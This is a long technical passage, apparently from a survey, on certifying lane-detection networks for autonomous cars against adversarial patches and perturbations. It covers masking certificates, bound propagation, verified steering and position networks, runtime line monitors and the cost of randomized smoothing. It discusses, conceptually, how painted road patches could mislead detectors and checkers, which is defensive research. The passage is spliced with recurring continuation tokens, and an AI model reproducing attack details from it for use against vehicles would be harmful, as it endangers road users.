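If t is at least as large as u, that clean image also won't cause a false alarm. To limit the movement to 16 pixels, t and u could both be 8. A test on recorded images can measure u, but a car that receives a patched image can't. On the road, the only guarantee is that the software's output is within t of a prediction the patch didn't influence.

The test needs far fewer runs than median voting, and the patch may influence all the masked views except one. Ten full-height masks, each 200 columns wide, are enough for the 120-column patch. Counting the run on the unmasked image, that makes 11 runs per frame, which take about 0.04 seconds at 300 images a second, just within the 0.05 seconds between frames at 20 frames per second.

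The drawback is that an attacker can always cause an alarm. A patch that shifts the output by 25 pixels no longer steers the car, but it can make the system hand control back to a driver who isn't ready. The software could briefly keep following the last path it accepted, but this would need its own safety argument.

### When the mask hides the lane

A mask must be at least as large as the patch, so masking a large patch also hides the road the software needs to measure. Covering the 3.6 m by 36 m patch removes the entire lane between 7 and 43 m. The network must then estimate where the line is at 20 m using only the road before 7 m, the road beyond 43 m and the neighbouring lanes.

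This may work on a straight road. But in a bend of 500 m radius, a straight line drawn between the correct positions at 7 and 43 m misses the lane by 0.30 m at 20 m, almost all of the 0.31 m allowed in the earlier control example. A network can do better if it can infer the bend from a neighbouring lane or a barrier, but not every road has one. If t is smaller than this error, ordinary bends cause alarms, while a larger t lets the patch move the line by a similar amount without causing an alarm.

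When the lane is hidden, a network may also predict a typical one, straight ahead and centred on the car. The attacker cannot influence this masked prediction, but it contains little information about the actual road. Suppose the real lane bends left and a patch makes the detector report a straight one. The normal output then agrees with the masked prediction, and if the other views agree too, the system raises no alarm. The proof is still correct because it does not cover the accuracy of masked predictions. Tests should therefore measure the error of masked predictions against the true lane, especially in bends.

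A rectangular mask wide enough to cover the 3.6 m patch at 7 m also hides about 22 m of road width at 43 m, including any neighbouring lanes. A mask that narrows with distance, as the patch does in the image, leaves those lanes visible. It needs a margin for slopes and the car's pitch, because the proof fails if any strip of the patch lies outside the mask. An error of 0.45 degrees, the average in the earlier flat-road measurements, shifts the image by about three rows at this resolution.

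Small patches are much easier to handle. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* describes a patch about 3 feet by 3 feet directly in front of the camera, covering 100 by 100 pixels of a 512 by 288 image. Masking it leaves most of both lane lines visible, so the masked predictions have a good chance of being accurate.

### Masking certificates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on masking has concentrated on classifiers. Some of the proofs carry over better than others from labels, which either match or don't, to lane positions, which can be 3 or 30 pixels apart.

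The agreement test is a numerical version of a condition that Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe for labels in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*. The usual methods can certify an image only if every masked view gets the correct label. The paper's method, HiCert, also accepts a wrong label if the network's confidence in it is low. In use, it raises an alarm if any masked view gets a label that differs from the normal output or has low confidence. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2 per cent of the image, the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy was 0.1 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for the best previous method.

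The argument also applies to lane positions if the detector returns a confidence with each prediction. Suppose that on the clean image every masked prediction is either within t of the correct position or below a confidence threshold. On a patched image, the mask that covers the patch gives the same prediction and confidence as it does on the clean image. If that confidence is below the threshold, it triggers the alarm. Otherwise the prediction is within t of the correct position, and any output that passes the agreement test is within 2t of it.

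This version needs a detector that returns a measure of confidence along with its predictions, because a plain number such as a polynomial coefficient doesn't include one. Openpilot's old network returned a standard deviation for each output, and row-anchor detectors return a probability for each cell. Either could work, because the proof only requires the software to calculate the confidence from the masked view. The confidence doesn't have to be well calibrated, though a poor measure would cause more false alarms or certify fewer images.

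*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) aims to recover the correct label instead of raising an alarm. It arranges the masks so that each possible patch position is covered by several of them, usually six. If the predictions differ, the method looks for a label that appears exactly six times. It needs only one round of masking, whereas PatchCleanser, the established method, tries pairs of masks. On ImageNet with patches of 2 per cent, Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5 per cent, compared with 62.1 for PatchCleanser.

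This result needs caution because the four theorems prove only that the masks cover the patch, not that the method returns the right label. A patch covering 2 per cent of a 224 by 224 image is about 32 pixels wide. With 48-pixel masks, the paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Only six of these are guaranteed to hide the patch, and the theorems do not rule out an attacker making six of the others agree on a wrong label.

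The rule fails even earlier for lane positions, because predicted positions rarely match exactly. The software could look for six predictions close together, but the attacker could produce such a cluster too. A median would need more than half of the views to be free of the patch, which was the purpose of the narrow visible bands. CertMask's arrangement of masks is still useful, because the agreement test only requires the masks to cover each position once. CertMask's formula for this coverage gives the ten masks used for the 120-column patch.

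PatchCleanser's two rounds give a recovery certificate for numbers, with some loss of precision. Suppose that on the clean image, every prediction with one or two masks lies within t of a reference position. On the patched image, the software looks for a first mask whose prediction changes by at most 2t when any second mask is added, and reports that first-mask prediction. The mask that covers the patch always passes this check, because predictions with it are the same as on the clean image, so they all lie within t of the reference and within 2t of each other.

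Another mask may pass as well, with the patch still visible. But one of the second masks the software tried with it covers the patch, and that prediction is within t of the reference. The reported position is within 2t of this prediction, so it is within

2t + t = 3t

of the reference. With labels nothing is lost, since two labels that both equal a third are equal to each other. With positions, small differences add up. To stay within 16 pixels, all the one-mask and two-mask predictions on the clean image would have to be within 5.3 pixels of the reference, even with up to half of the columns hidden. Ten masks give 55 views, counting single masks and pairs.

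This certificate still has to start from a clean image. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that existing masking methods for recovery can't certify an image once a patch has changed its label. Their method can, by blanking out up to four regions at once. It needs the extra masks because the clean image is one patch away from the received one, so a certificate for a patched image must also allow for a second patch.

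The table gives their results on clean ImageNet images. The last column gives the share of images for which the certificate would still hold after an attacker added a patch.

| Method and patch | Correct without attack | Certified | Certified after patching too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCert, 16 by 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| Voting over visible bands, 16 by 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
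| MRCert, 32 by 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| Voting over visible bands, 32 by 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |

A patch 32 pixels wide takes up a seventh of the width of these images, about the same share as 120 of 800 columns. At this size, the figure in the final column of the table has already dropped to 15.6 per cent. That figure depends on the same condition that PatchCURE, a faster relative of PatchCleanser, needs to withstand two patches. PatchCURE certified no images against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or more. The 3.6 m road patch takes up 40 per cent of the image width.

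For lane positions, MRCert would need a tolerance at each stage of its comparisons, and the tolerances would add up as they do with two masks. Four 200-column masks could also hide the entire 800-column image. Median voting avoids both problems because its bounds for an already patched image come from the same views as the prediction. However, voting lowered ordinary accuracy by about ten percentage points for the method in the table, and a lane detector limited to narrow strips of road could lose more.

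## Bounding the output from the network's weights

Bound propagation uses a detector's weights to calculate limits on its output for a whole threat set. It works out layer by layer which values the neurons can take, and it applies to the original network, without smoothing or masking. The aircraft keypoint proofs described earlier also start from the network's weights. For road driving, the published work covers networks that estimate a steering angle, a waypoint or the car's position.

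### A network with two neurons

A neuron in a linear layer multiplies each input by a weight, then sums the results and a constant. If each input lies in a known interval, the neuron's value is highest when inputs with positive weights are at the top of their intervals and inputs with negative weights are at the bottom. It is lowest when each input is at the opposite end. Many networks then pass the result through a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

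Suppose an invented network reads two pixels. Let x₁ and x₂ be their changes from the original image, in brightness steps, and let y be the position of a lane line, in pixels from some reference column:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1

z₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 3

y = ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(z₁)

If each pixel changes by at most one step either way, z₁ lies between −1 and 3, and z₂ between 1 and 5. After the ReLUs, the intervals are 0 to 3 and 1 to 5, so the lowest possible y is 1 − 3 = −2 and the highest is 5 − 0 = 5.

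This is interval bound propagation, which *Verified SHAP* (2026) counts among the simplest techniques of its kind. Its bounds are correct but much too wide, because the real output stays between 1 and 2. y could reach 5 only if both pixels brightened to raise z₂ and darkened to lower z₁ at the same time. The method doesn't rule this out because it treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same pixels.

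Linear bound propagation keeps that connection by placing straight lines above and below each ReLU. In the terms of *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), z₂ is active, because it is always positive and its ReLU changes nothing. A neuron that is never positive is inactive and contributes zero. But z₁ can have either sign, which makes it unstable. For an unstable neuron with limits l and u, the lines are

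αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. With a slope of 1, this gives

z₁ ≤ ReLU(z₁) ≤ 0.75z₁ + 0.75

Substituting these lines into the formula for y gives

y ≤ z₂ − z₁ = 2

y ≥ z₂ − 0.75z₁ − 0.75 = 0.25(x₁ + x₂) + 1.5 ≥ 1

The limits here are exact, but with a slope of 0 for the lower line, the upper limit on y would be 5 again. A widely used method called α-CROWN therefore searches for the best slopes, as Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*.

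In the next table, the pixels may change by two steps instead of one. Both neurons are then unstable, and even the best slopes leave a gap.

| Permitted change per pixel | True range of y | Linear limits | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | −2 to 5 |
| 2 steps | 0 to 2 | −0.625 to 2.625 | −5 to 7 |
| 2 steps, in four pieces | 0 to 2 | −0.25 to 2.25 | not calculated |

For the last row, the software splits each pixel's range in half, which makes four combinations. It bounds each combination separately and keeps the worst limits.

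### Why the bounds are certain and why they widen

Each step of the calculation encloses every value that the previous step allows, so no image in the threat set can push the output past the final limits. The calculation uses no random samples, so the result needs no confidence level, although a strict proof has to allow for rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Failure to prove a tolerance doesn't mean an attack exists, because the limits may be wider than the true range.

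The excess grows with depth, since each layer starts from limits that earlier layers have widened. Ghalan and colleagues found that adding depth instead of width, with the same number of neurons, made their certified bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide. For interval arithmetic, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) derives the growth in linear networks with random starting weights. With 500 neurons in a layer, the calculated interval is about 18 times as wide as the true range, and with four such layers it is at least 300 times as wide. Training changes the weights, so these figures don't describe a finished lane detector.

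A wider threat set makes more neurons unstable, as in the example. Chiu and colleagues say this is why methods based on linear limits become less effective for larger changes, even when combined with splitting.

Image size matters most when the threat set is an L2 ball. The smallest box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Ultra Fast Lane Detection's input has 691,200 values, so a box that contains every change of L2 size 0.36 also contains changes of size 299. Linear methods can use the ball itself at the input, but α-CROWN still puts boxes around the neurons in deeper layers. Chiu and colleagues replaced these boxes with tighter shapes and tested them on networks for handwritten digits and for photographs 32 pixels wide. Sampling-based bounds avoid this problem because their proof doesn't depend on the network's structure.

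Splitting the input ranges can't practically tighten a bound over 691,200 values, because halving each range once would produce 2^691,200 pieces. Limiting the changes to a road patch helps little. The 3.6 m by 36 m patch from the previous section covers about 13,400 pixels, so about 40,000 colour values can still vary freely between 0 and 1. Each permitted patch position would also need its own calculation.

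For a lane curve, the offset at a fixed distance L, c₀ + c₁L + c₂L²/2, is a weighted sum of the network's outputs, so the software can add it to the network as one more linear layer. Linear bound propagation then bounds the offset directly, and coefficient errors that always cancel can also cancel in the bound. The same method works for a polynomial evaluated at a fixed image row and for the midpoint between two lines. A row-anchor average is harder to bound because turning scores into probabilities involves exponentials and a division, which need their own linear bounds.

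### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

Ghalan and colleagues avoided the problem of image size by letting only one number vary for each camera position. In the CARLA driving simulator, they rendered the same view in clear conditions and in fog, at night or in low sun. Their threat set contains every blend of the two images:

image = clear + s × (condition − clear), for s from 0 to 1

They trained two steering networks for a highway and two for an arterial road with tighter bends. For each road, one network learned from clear conditions only and a wider one learned from all four conditions. The highway networks take images of 84 by 28 pixels, while the arterial networks needed larger images to pass the driving tests. All four have three convolutional and two fully connected layers, and learned to imitate a larger network that nobody tried to verify.

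The calculation used CROWN, the basic form of linear bound propagation, at one camera position for every eighth steering command. For each position, it bounded how far the steering could move from the same network's output on the clear image. Ghalan and colleagues split the range of s into 16 pieces and kept the worst limits. With only four pieces, one bound was 7 per cent above the tolerance. Optimising the slopes took far longer and barely improved the bounds.

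For the road-averaged criterion described earlier, each position could have its own value of s, and the worst possible average had to stay within the steering tolerance of 0.84 degrees. The table compares the verdicts with simulated drives at full strength, in which a car could be up to 0.668 m from the centre and still be in its lane.

| Network | ReLUs | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
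| Highway, clear training | 5,152 | 0.40 m, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway, mixed training | 15,456 | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Arterial, clear training | 50,944 | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, mixed training | 101,888 | 0.59 m, not certified | 0.30 m, not certified | 0.67 m, certified |

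The certificate's verdict matched the outcome of the drive in all six highway cases and four of the six arterial-road cases. The table omits clear conditions, where the steering change is zero by definition and the certificate is vacuous. Computing each bound took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

In the two cases without a match, the network with mixed training drove safely through fog and at night but received no certificate. Actual violations, rather than loose bounds, prevented certification. Ghalan and colleagues found combinations of strengths, different at each position, that pushed the average to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. No single strength along the whole road pushed it past the tolerance. Real fog varies along a road, but it would rarely vary in the one pattern that always pushes the car the same way. A developer who considers such patterns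 impossible could certify a smaller threat set in which neighbouring positions have similar strengths.

The arterial network with clear training had an average steering change above the tolerance at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun, but not at full strength. In full fog, the change was 0.69 times the tolerance, so a calculation for full fog alone would have certified the network. At 41 per cent strength, it was 1.01 times the tolerance. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at 60 per cent. Ghalan and colleagues present these as failures that testing only the rendered conditions would miss, but they have not yet run simulator drives at the intermediate strengths.

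The weakness of averaging discussed earlier may also have affected these results. The car left its lane on every attempted lap in full fog and full low sun, where the average change was well within the tolerance. The larger changes at intermediate strengths can't have caused those failures. More likely, errors in different directions cancelled out in the average, or the car reached positions not represented in the bounded images. The correct verdict in these two cases therefore supports the method less than the count of matches suggests.

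The spacing of the positions adds to the doubt. At five steering commands a second and 8.94 m/s, bounding every eighth position leaves gaps of 1.6 seconds, or about 14 m of road. The tolerance assumes that an error lasting 1.85 seconds can take the car out of its lane, so most such errors would cover only one or two bounded positions.

In the certified low-sun drive on the arterial road, the car used all of the space beside it. The certificate limits only the additional steering change, and its tolerance assigns all 0.668 m of that space to this change. That leaves no room for the car's ordinary wander, which was already 0.40 m with this network in clear conditions.

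Blends may also differ from the conditions they represent. Before choosing blends, Ghalan and colleagues tried a physical model of fog that reproduced the rendered images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the rendered fog. An image that looks right can have the wrong effect on the steering, and a half-strength blend may not affect a network as real thin fog would.

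### Networks that estimate a position on the road

The most complete result for a position comes from a very simple synthetic scene: a flat road with a centre line, two side lines and a black sky. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, trained a network to estimate a camera's sideways offset and viewing angle from grey images of this scene, each 32 by 32 pixels. A formula generates every image, so the true offset is always known, and the proof can bound the error itself rather than the change from an earlier answer.

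The Tiler method divides all possible offsets and angles into small cells. For each cell, it calculates the range of brightness each pixel can have, then the range of outputs the network can produce. The largest distance between these outputs and the true values in the cell bounds the network's error there. Tiler finds this output range by solving an exact optimisation problem, which gives tighter limits than linear bound propagation but takes longer.

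The work covered 960,000 cells and took about 15 hours on 40 processors. At the scale Yang and Rinard suggest, roughly 5 cm per unit, the offset ranged over about 4 m. They proved that the offset error never exceeds 63 cm in this range and stays below 13 cm for 99 per cent of it. The angle error is at most 7.13 degrees. Sampling found errors of up to 46 cm and 4.08 degrees, so the bounds are not far from the true worst case.

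The number of cells is the main obstacle to a realistic version. If the camera's pitch were added as a third variable with 100 steps, the same calculation would take about two months. Shadows, worn paint and other cars would add many more variables, few of which have an exact formula. Larger cells don't necessarily save time, because they make more neurons unstable. Yang and Rinard found that the total time went up again beyond a certain cell size.

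Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, replaced the formula with a second neural network that generates an image for any given distance and angle. The network under test estimated the distance to a lane marking from images of 16 by 16 pixels. In 208 hours, their tool proved an error below 0.25 m in 55 per cent of 400 cells, found a failure in 14 per cent and reached no answer in the rest. These proofs hold only for images that the second network can generate, and a camera image may differ from all of them. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a similar arrangement for steering networks, with the same restriction.

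Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, verified only the last few layers of a full-sized network that Audi had developed to calculate a car's next waypoint and direction. They give no image size, but note that such networks often take images with millions of pixels. They ran the network on recordings from a section of the German A9 motorway, noted the ranges of values at a late layer, and used these ranges as the threat set. A small classifier used the same layer's values to determine whether the road was bending right.

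They proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right, but could not prove that it never suggests going straight on in such a bend, which is the more useful property for a lane-keeping car. The proof holds only if a monitor raises a warning whenever a value leaves its recorded range and the classifier recognises every right-hand bend. If someone tampers with the image so that the late layer's values resemble those for a left-hand bend, the classifier no longer reports a right-hand bend and the proof doesn't apply.

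In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues trained a network for a small robot car to find the centre of a path on a Lego road. The network takes greyscale images of 112 by 112 pixels and returns two coordinates. Small changes to every pixel should move these coordinates only slightly. The table shows the limits that a verification toolbox calculated for one image, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

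| Largest change per pixel | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001, ordinary training | 9 to 107 | 19 to 97 |
| 0.001, training with the property as a goal | 8 to 107 | 15 to 97 |
| 0.01, either training | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 |

For an input change of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, the bounds on the output cover most of the image. At 0.01 they are vacuous. Bukhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is sensitive to its input, but loose bounds would give the same result even if the network were not sensitive. An attack that moved the output by dozens of pixels would show that it is.

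Several other tools failed before producing any bounds. Two could not process the network's operations, one stopped with an error, and one ended without a verdict. Another, α,β-CROWN, needed modification because it was built mainly for classifiers. Bukhari and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to max-pooling and tanh layers, which many tools handle badly. Choosing a lane detector's layers to suit the verification tool should therefore make the detector easier to verify.

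### Turning or shifting the camera

Certificates for small changes don't cover a camera that has turned slightly in its mount. But two photographs of a flat scene are related by a homography, a formula that converts each point's position in one image to its position in the other. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use homographies to build a threat set from the camera's angle or position, and name road markings as one possible use.

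The method first expresses each pixel's brightness as a function of a variable such as the camera's sideways angle. It fits straight lines just above and below this function at sample points. The function could still cross the lines between those points, so the method calculates how fast the function can change and shifts the lines outwards until no crossing is possible. A verification tool then propagates these bounds through the network. As with the fog blends, the threat set has only a few variables, however large the image is.

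So far the tests cover only classifiers. For sideways turns of up to 5 degrees, Durand and colleagues certified 25 per cent of handwritten digits, 7 per cent of small photographs and no traffic signs. A classifier that detects whether a runway is visible was certified to keep its answer in 16 per cent of images for shifts of 10 cm, and in 1 per cent for turns of 1 degree. The method also assumes a flat scene, an unobstructed view of it and images already corrected for lens distortion. Hilly roads aren't flat, and traffic often blocks the view of the road.

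A lane detector would need a different property from a classifier, because its answer should change when the camera turns. With the example camera's focal length of 1,000 pixels, a turn of 1 degree moves a distant line by about 17 pixels, more than the 16-pixel limit at 20 m. The certificate should therefore bound the gap between the detector's answer and the position to which the homography moves the line. If the software doesn't know about the turn, it would place the line 35 cm to one side at 20 m even with a perfect detector.

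### Checking the lines instead of the network

A separate program can also check each proposed lane line while the car is driving, without any proof about the network. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes a small monitor that does this. In that paper, a "certificate" is the evidence that the main software sends to the monitor, not a proof about every image in a threat set. For lanes, the evidence is a digitally signed camera image, the left and right lines as second-degree curves seen from above, and some image-processing settings.

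The monitor first tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart (12 feet, or 3.66 m, on a US motorway). It then looks for bright areas and edges in the image and compares them with the proposed curve. The best match must lie on the curve and be strong enough. In recordings from cars running openpilot, the monitor caught several wrong lines, though openpilot corrected them within a few seconds. Each check took 0.18 seconds, too long for a camera that delivers 20 frames a second. The monitor also rejected a correct line that was badly faded, and it can't confirm lines hidden behind other cars.

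Jackson and colleagues wanted a monitor simple enough for formal verification. Their lane monitor has 325 lines of code, but they had not yet verified it. They also tested a version that uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, to confirm that a line lies on the ground. They were responding to a video in which a Tesla with Autopilot nearly hit a concrete barrier, apparently because sunlight on the barrier looked like a lane line. When they recreated this situation with coloured tape, the LiDAR check rejected a raised line that looked normal in the camera image.

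The checker in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* is itself a neural network. It takes the strip of image around each proposed line, straightens it, and classifies the line as real or fake. The table gives its error rates at a setting that rejects about 4 to 5 per cent of real lines. For attacks that target both the detector and the checker, the table also gives the misses at a setting that rejects only 1 per cent of real lines.

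| Attack | Fake lines missed, detector targeted | Fake lines missed, both targeted | Both targeted, 1% of real lines rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to every pixel | 3.9% | 9.8% | 49.6% |
| Patch of fixed size in the image | 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Patch that shrinks with distance | 1.7% | 2.3% | 9.9% |

The check takes only about 3 milliseconds, but no proof guarantees these rates. The attacks on both networks fooled the detector first and then the checker, in separate steps. An attack that optimises both steps together might do better. At 27 frames per second, rejecting 5 per cent of real lines would also mean more than one false rejection per line each second, if the errors are spread evenly.

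All of these checks have trouble with a patch that looks like a real pair of lane lines. Suppose the patch hides the old markings and shows two new lines, each 0.6 m further right. The new lines are parallel and the right distance apart, so they pass the geometric test. They match the image because the paint is there, and the LiDAR detects them on the ground. The learned checker receives a strip containing an ordinary line. Its training examples of fake lines began on a real line and drifted away with distance, so none was a complete line parallel to the real one.

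Bounding the network wouldn't solve this problem. If the threat set includes patches that can show such lines, any detector that follows paint will follow them, so a correct bound has to be at least 0.6 m wide. A narrower bound is possible only if the detector can locate the lane from something the patch doesn't cover, such as a kerb or the neighbouring lanes.

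## Running a certification and judging its result

A developer has to combine these methods into one test to get a figure for a particular lane detector. The protocol below uses median smoothing, which works with any detector, and the running example of a lane centre 20 m ahead.

1. Fix the camera and road assumptions: focal length, camera height, lane width, car width, and the slopes and pitch angles that the claim covers.
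2. Choose the number the controller steers by, such as the lateral offset of the lane centre at 20 m.
3. Set the tolerance for that number. In the earlier control example it was 0.31 m, or about 16 pixels.
4. Choose the threat set and the noise, here an L2 radius of 0.36 and noise of 0.25. State whether the radius refers to the camera image or to the smaller image the network receives. Compare noise levels only on frames outside the test set.
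5. Retrain the detector on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of it, then freeze all weights and settings.
6. Collect labelled test frames from many drives, including bends, night driving, worn markings and moments when the car is off centre.
7. Run the complete software on 2,000 noisy copies of each frame, from the denoiser to the offset in metres. Record a missing lane as infinity.
8. Sort the offsets and take the bounds at the ranks for the chosen confidence. For 99.999 per cent, these are near the 100th and the 1,900th.
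9. Report the share of frames in which the whole interval lies within the tolerance of the labelled lane centre. Frames without a finite interval count as failures.

For a patch certificate, masked views replace the noisy copies, and the ranks depend on how many views a patch can touch.

### Why the interval needs a label

The bounds in step 8 limit how far the output can move from the detector's own answer, which may already be wrong. The invented frames below give positions relative to the labelled lane centre, with a tolerance of 0.31 m.

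| Frame | Prediction | Certified interval | Width | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 m | −0.08 to 0.16 m | 0.24 m | passes |
| B | 0.27 m | 0.15 to 0.39 m | 0.24 m | fails |
| C | 3.60 m | 3.55 to 3.65 m | 0.10 m | fails |

Frame C has the narrowest interval because the detector has found the neighboring lane and reports it consistently. Frame B's prediction is acceptable, but an attack could push it past the limit.

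The test is slightly strict, because the 0.31 m already allows for normal detection errors and the comparison with the label counts them again.

Comparing how often the original and smoothed detectors are within tolerance on untouched frames helps explain the result. The drop from the original detector's share to the smoothed detector's share is the accuracy lost to noise. The further drop to the certified share comes from allowing for attacks.

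The average certified radius can be a misleading measure of robustness. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. The paper also found that training methods which raised the average made classifiers less robust on hard images.

The lane equivalent is a detector that ignores the image and always reports a straight lane centred on the car. No attack can change its output, so its interval has zero width at any perturbation radius. If the car is centred, it also passes the labelled test on straight roads and in gentle bends. At 20 m ahead, the lane centre in a bend of radius R metres is about 200/R metres to the side, so the detector fails only in bends with a radius below about 650 m. Reporting its score next to the real detector's shows how much of the result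 comes from easy roads.

### The cost of 2,000 copies

A processor that handles 300 images a second needs 6.7 seconds to process 2,000 copies of a frame, and a car at 30 m/s travels 200 m in that time. A camera that delivers 20 frames a second leaves 0.05 seconds for each frame, enough for 15 copies. Certifying every frame with 2,000 copies would take about 133 such processors.

A denoiser adds to the running time. Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025), in *FS-IQA*, timed median smoothing on networks that rate image quality. With 2,000 copies, certifying an image took 4.2 seconds without a denoiser and 7.9 seconds with one.

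Fifteen copies are too few for the example's bounds. The highest bound they can give is the largest of the 15 answers, which is too low if every answer falls below the true 92.5th percentile. The chance of that is

0.925¹⁵ ≈ 0.31

so the confidence is only about 69 per cent for one bound, and 47 per cent that both bounds hold. Demanding 99.999 per cent rules out any radius at all, because all 15 answers fall below even the median once in 32,768 frames, or every 27 minutes. At 99 per cent per bound, 15 copies support a radius of 0.16.

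The next table gives the typical bound at a radius of 0.36 and 99.999 per cent confidence, for answers with a standard deviation of 4 pixels.

| Noisy copies | Time per frame | Certified shift |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.05 s | none |
| 200 | 0.67 s | 9.6 pixels |
| 2,000 | 6.7 s | 6.6 pixels |
| 10,000 | 33 s | 6.1 pixels |

Cutting the copies from 2,000 to 200 widens the bound by less than half and keeps it within 16 pixels. In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) report a similar trade-off for classifiers, where using 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly shrank the radius by about 20 per cent at the same confidence.

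### Testing offline and certifying in the car

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, point out that "certified defence" can mean a way of training, an evaluation on test data or a check on each input during use. The protocol above is an evaluation on test data. Running it on 10,000 frames with 2,000 copies each takes about 18.5 hours on one processor. Seferis and colleagues also describe certification as a test on sampled driving conditions, with results compared against acceptance criteria set beforehand.

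A check that runs in the car has to finish before the next frame and has no ground-truth label. If the tampering was smaller than the radius, the check can show that the clean median lies within an interval, but it can't show that the median is on the correct lane.

The car must still run the detector on several noisy copies of each frame, because the certificate covers only the smoothed model, but it can use far fewer copies than the offline test. Suppose it steers by the median of 15 answers. The median exceeds a limit only if at least eight of the answers do. If each noisy answer has at most a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the limit under attack, the median will exceed it at most about once in 30,000 frames.

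For an attack of size 0.36, the smoothing theorem gives such a limit at the percentile

Φ(1.28 + 1.44) ≈ 99.7 per cent

on the clean image. In the running example, this is 10.9 pixels from the middle, or about 12 pixels after allowing for sampling error with 10,000 offline copies. The 15-copy median can therefore stay within 16 pixels. But fewer than 0.3 per cent of the answers may be outliers on one side, compared with 7.5 per cent for the exact median. The car must also draw fresh noise that the attacker can't predict.

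### Failures per hour

At 99.999 per cent confidence, each bound may be wrong with a probability of 0.00001. A camera that delivers 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour, so certifying all of them permits up to

72,000 × 0.00001 = 0.72

expected failures per hour for each bound, or 1.44 for the two together. In an offline test of 10,000 frames, the same confidence permits 0.2 wrong intervals in total.

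A failure means the sampled bound falls short of the true percentile, often by a fraction of a pixel. It endangers the car only if an attack exploits the gap and the interval had no spare margin. Reducing the failure rate to one per bound every 1,000 hours moves the bound outward by only about a quarter of a pixel.

The choice of test frames usually adds more uncertainty. Even if all of 1,000 independent frames pass, the true share of failing frames could be as high as 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At 20 frames per second, that would be about one failing frame every 17 seconds. Consecutive frames at that rate are nearly identical, so the number of separate road scenes is a better guide to the sample size than the number of frames.

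### Cheaper certificates

Adding the noise later in the network can save time. FS-IQA runs the large part of the network once to reduce the image to 512 features, then adds noise to these features and runs only a small final part 2,000 times. Without a certificate, this takes 33 milliseconds, so it would fit between two camera frames, whereas denoised smoothing takes 7.4 seconds. Accuracy also drops less. At the heaviest noise, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.91, compared with 0.70 for the best method that adds noise to the image.

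Computing the certificate still takes 6.9 seconds, and it isn't a strict proof. Shumitskaya and colleagues measure how steeply the features change at the received image and assume this slope holds throughout the radius, but the features can change much more steeply a short distance away. A proven limit on the slope over the whole radius would make the certificate a strict proof, probably with a smaller radius. For real-time use, they suggest leaving out the certificate and testing robustness beforehand on similar images.

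Another option is to train a second network to predict the result of the sampling. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) replaces up to 10,000 runs of a classifier with one run of such a network. A calibration step on separate images lowers the network's predictions enough to be valid with high probability. The certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing. The method saves more computation than its preparation takes after about 100,000 images, which a car's camera produces in 83 minutes.

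That calibration assumes new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. This is reasonable for an offline test on clean frames, but an attacked frame breaks the assumption. An attacker could also target the second network itself.

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) propose ProxC, which approves a classifier's answer if the network's confidence on one noisy copy of the image exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on a few hundred clean images and count how often ProxC approves an image that the full certificate rejects. They then lower the permitted rate of such errors to allow for an attack.

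The certificate takes one run of the network and finding the label takes another 50, so the total is 51 runs instead of 2,000. The table gives the shares of ImageNet images certified with a ResNet-50 classifier.

| L2 radius | Ordinary smoothing | ProxC | Wrong approvals measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | none | none |

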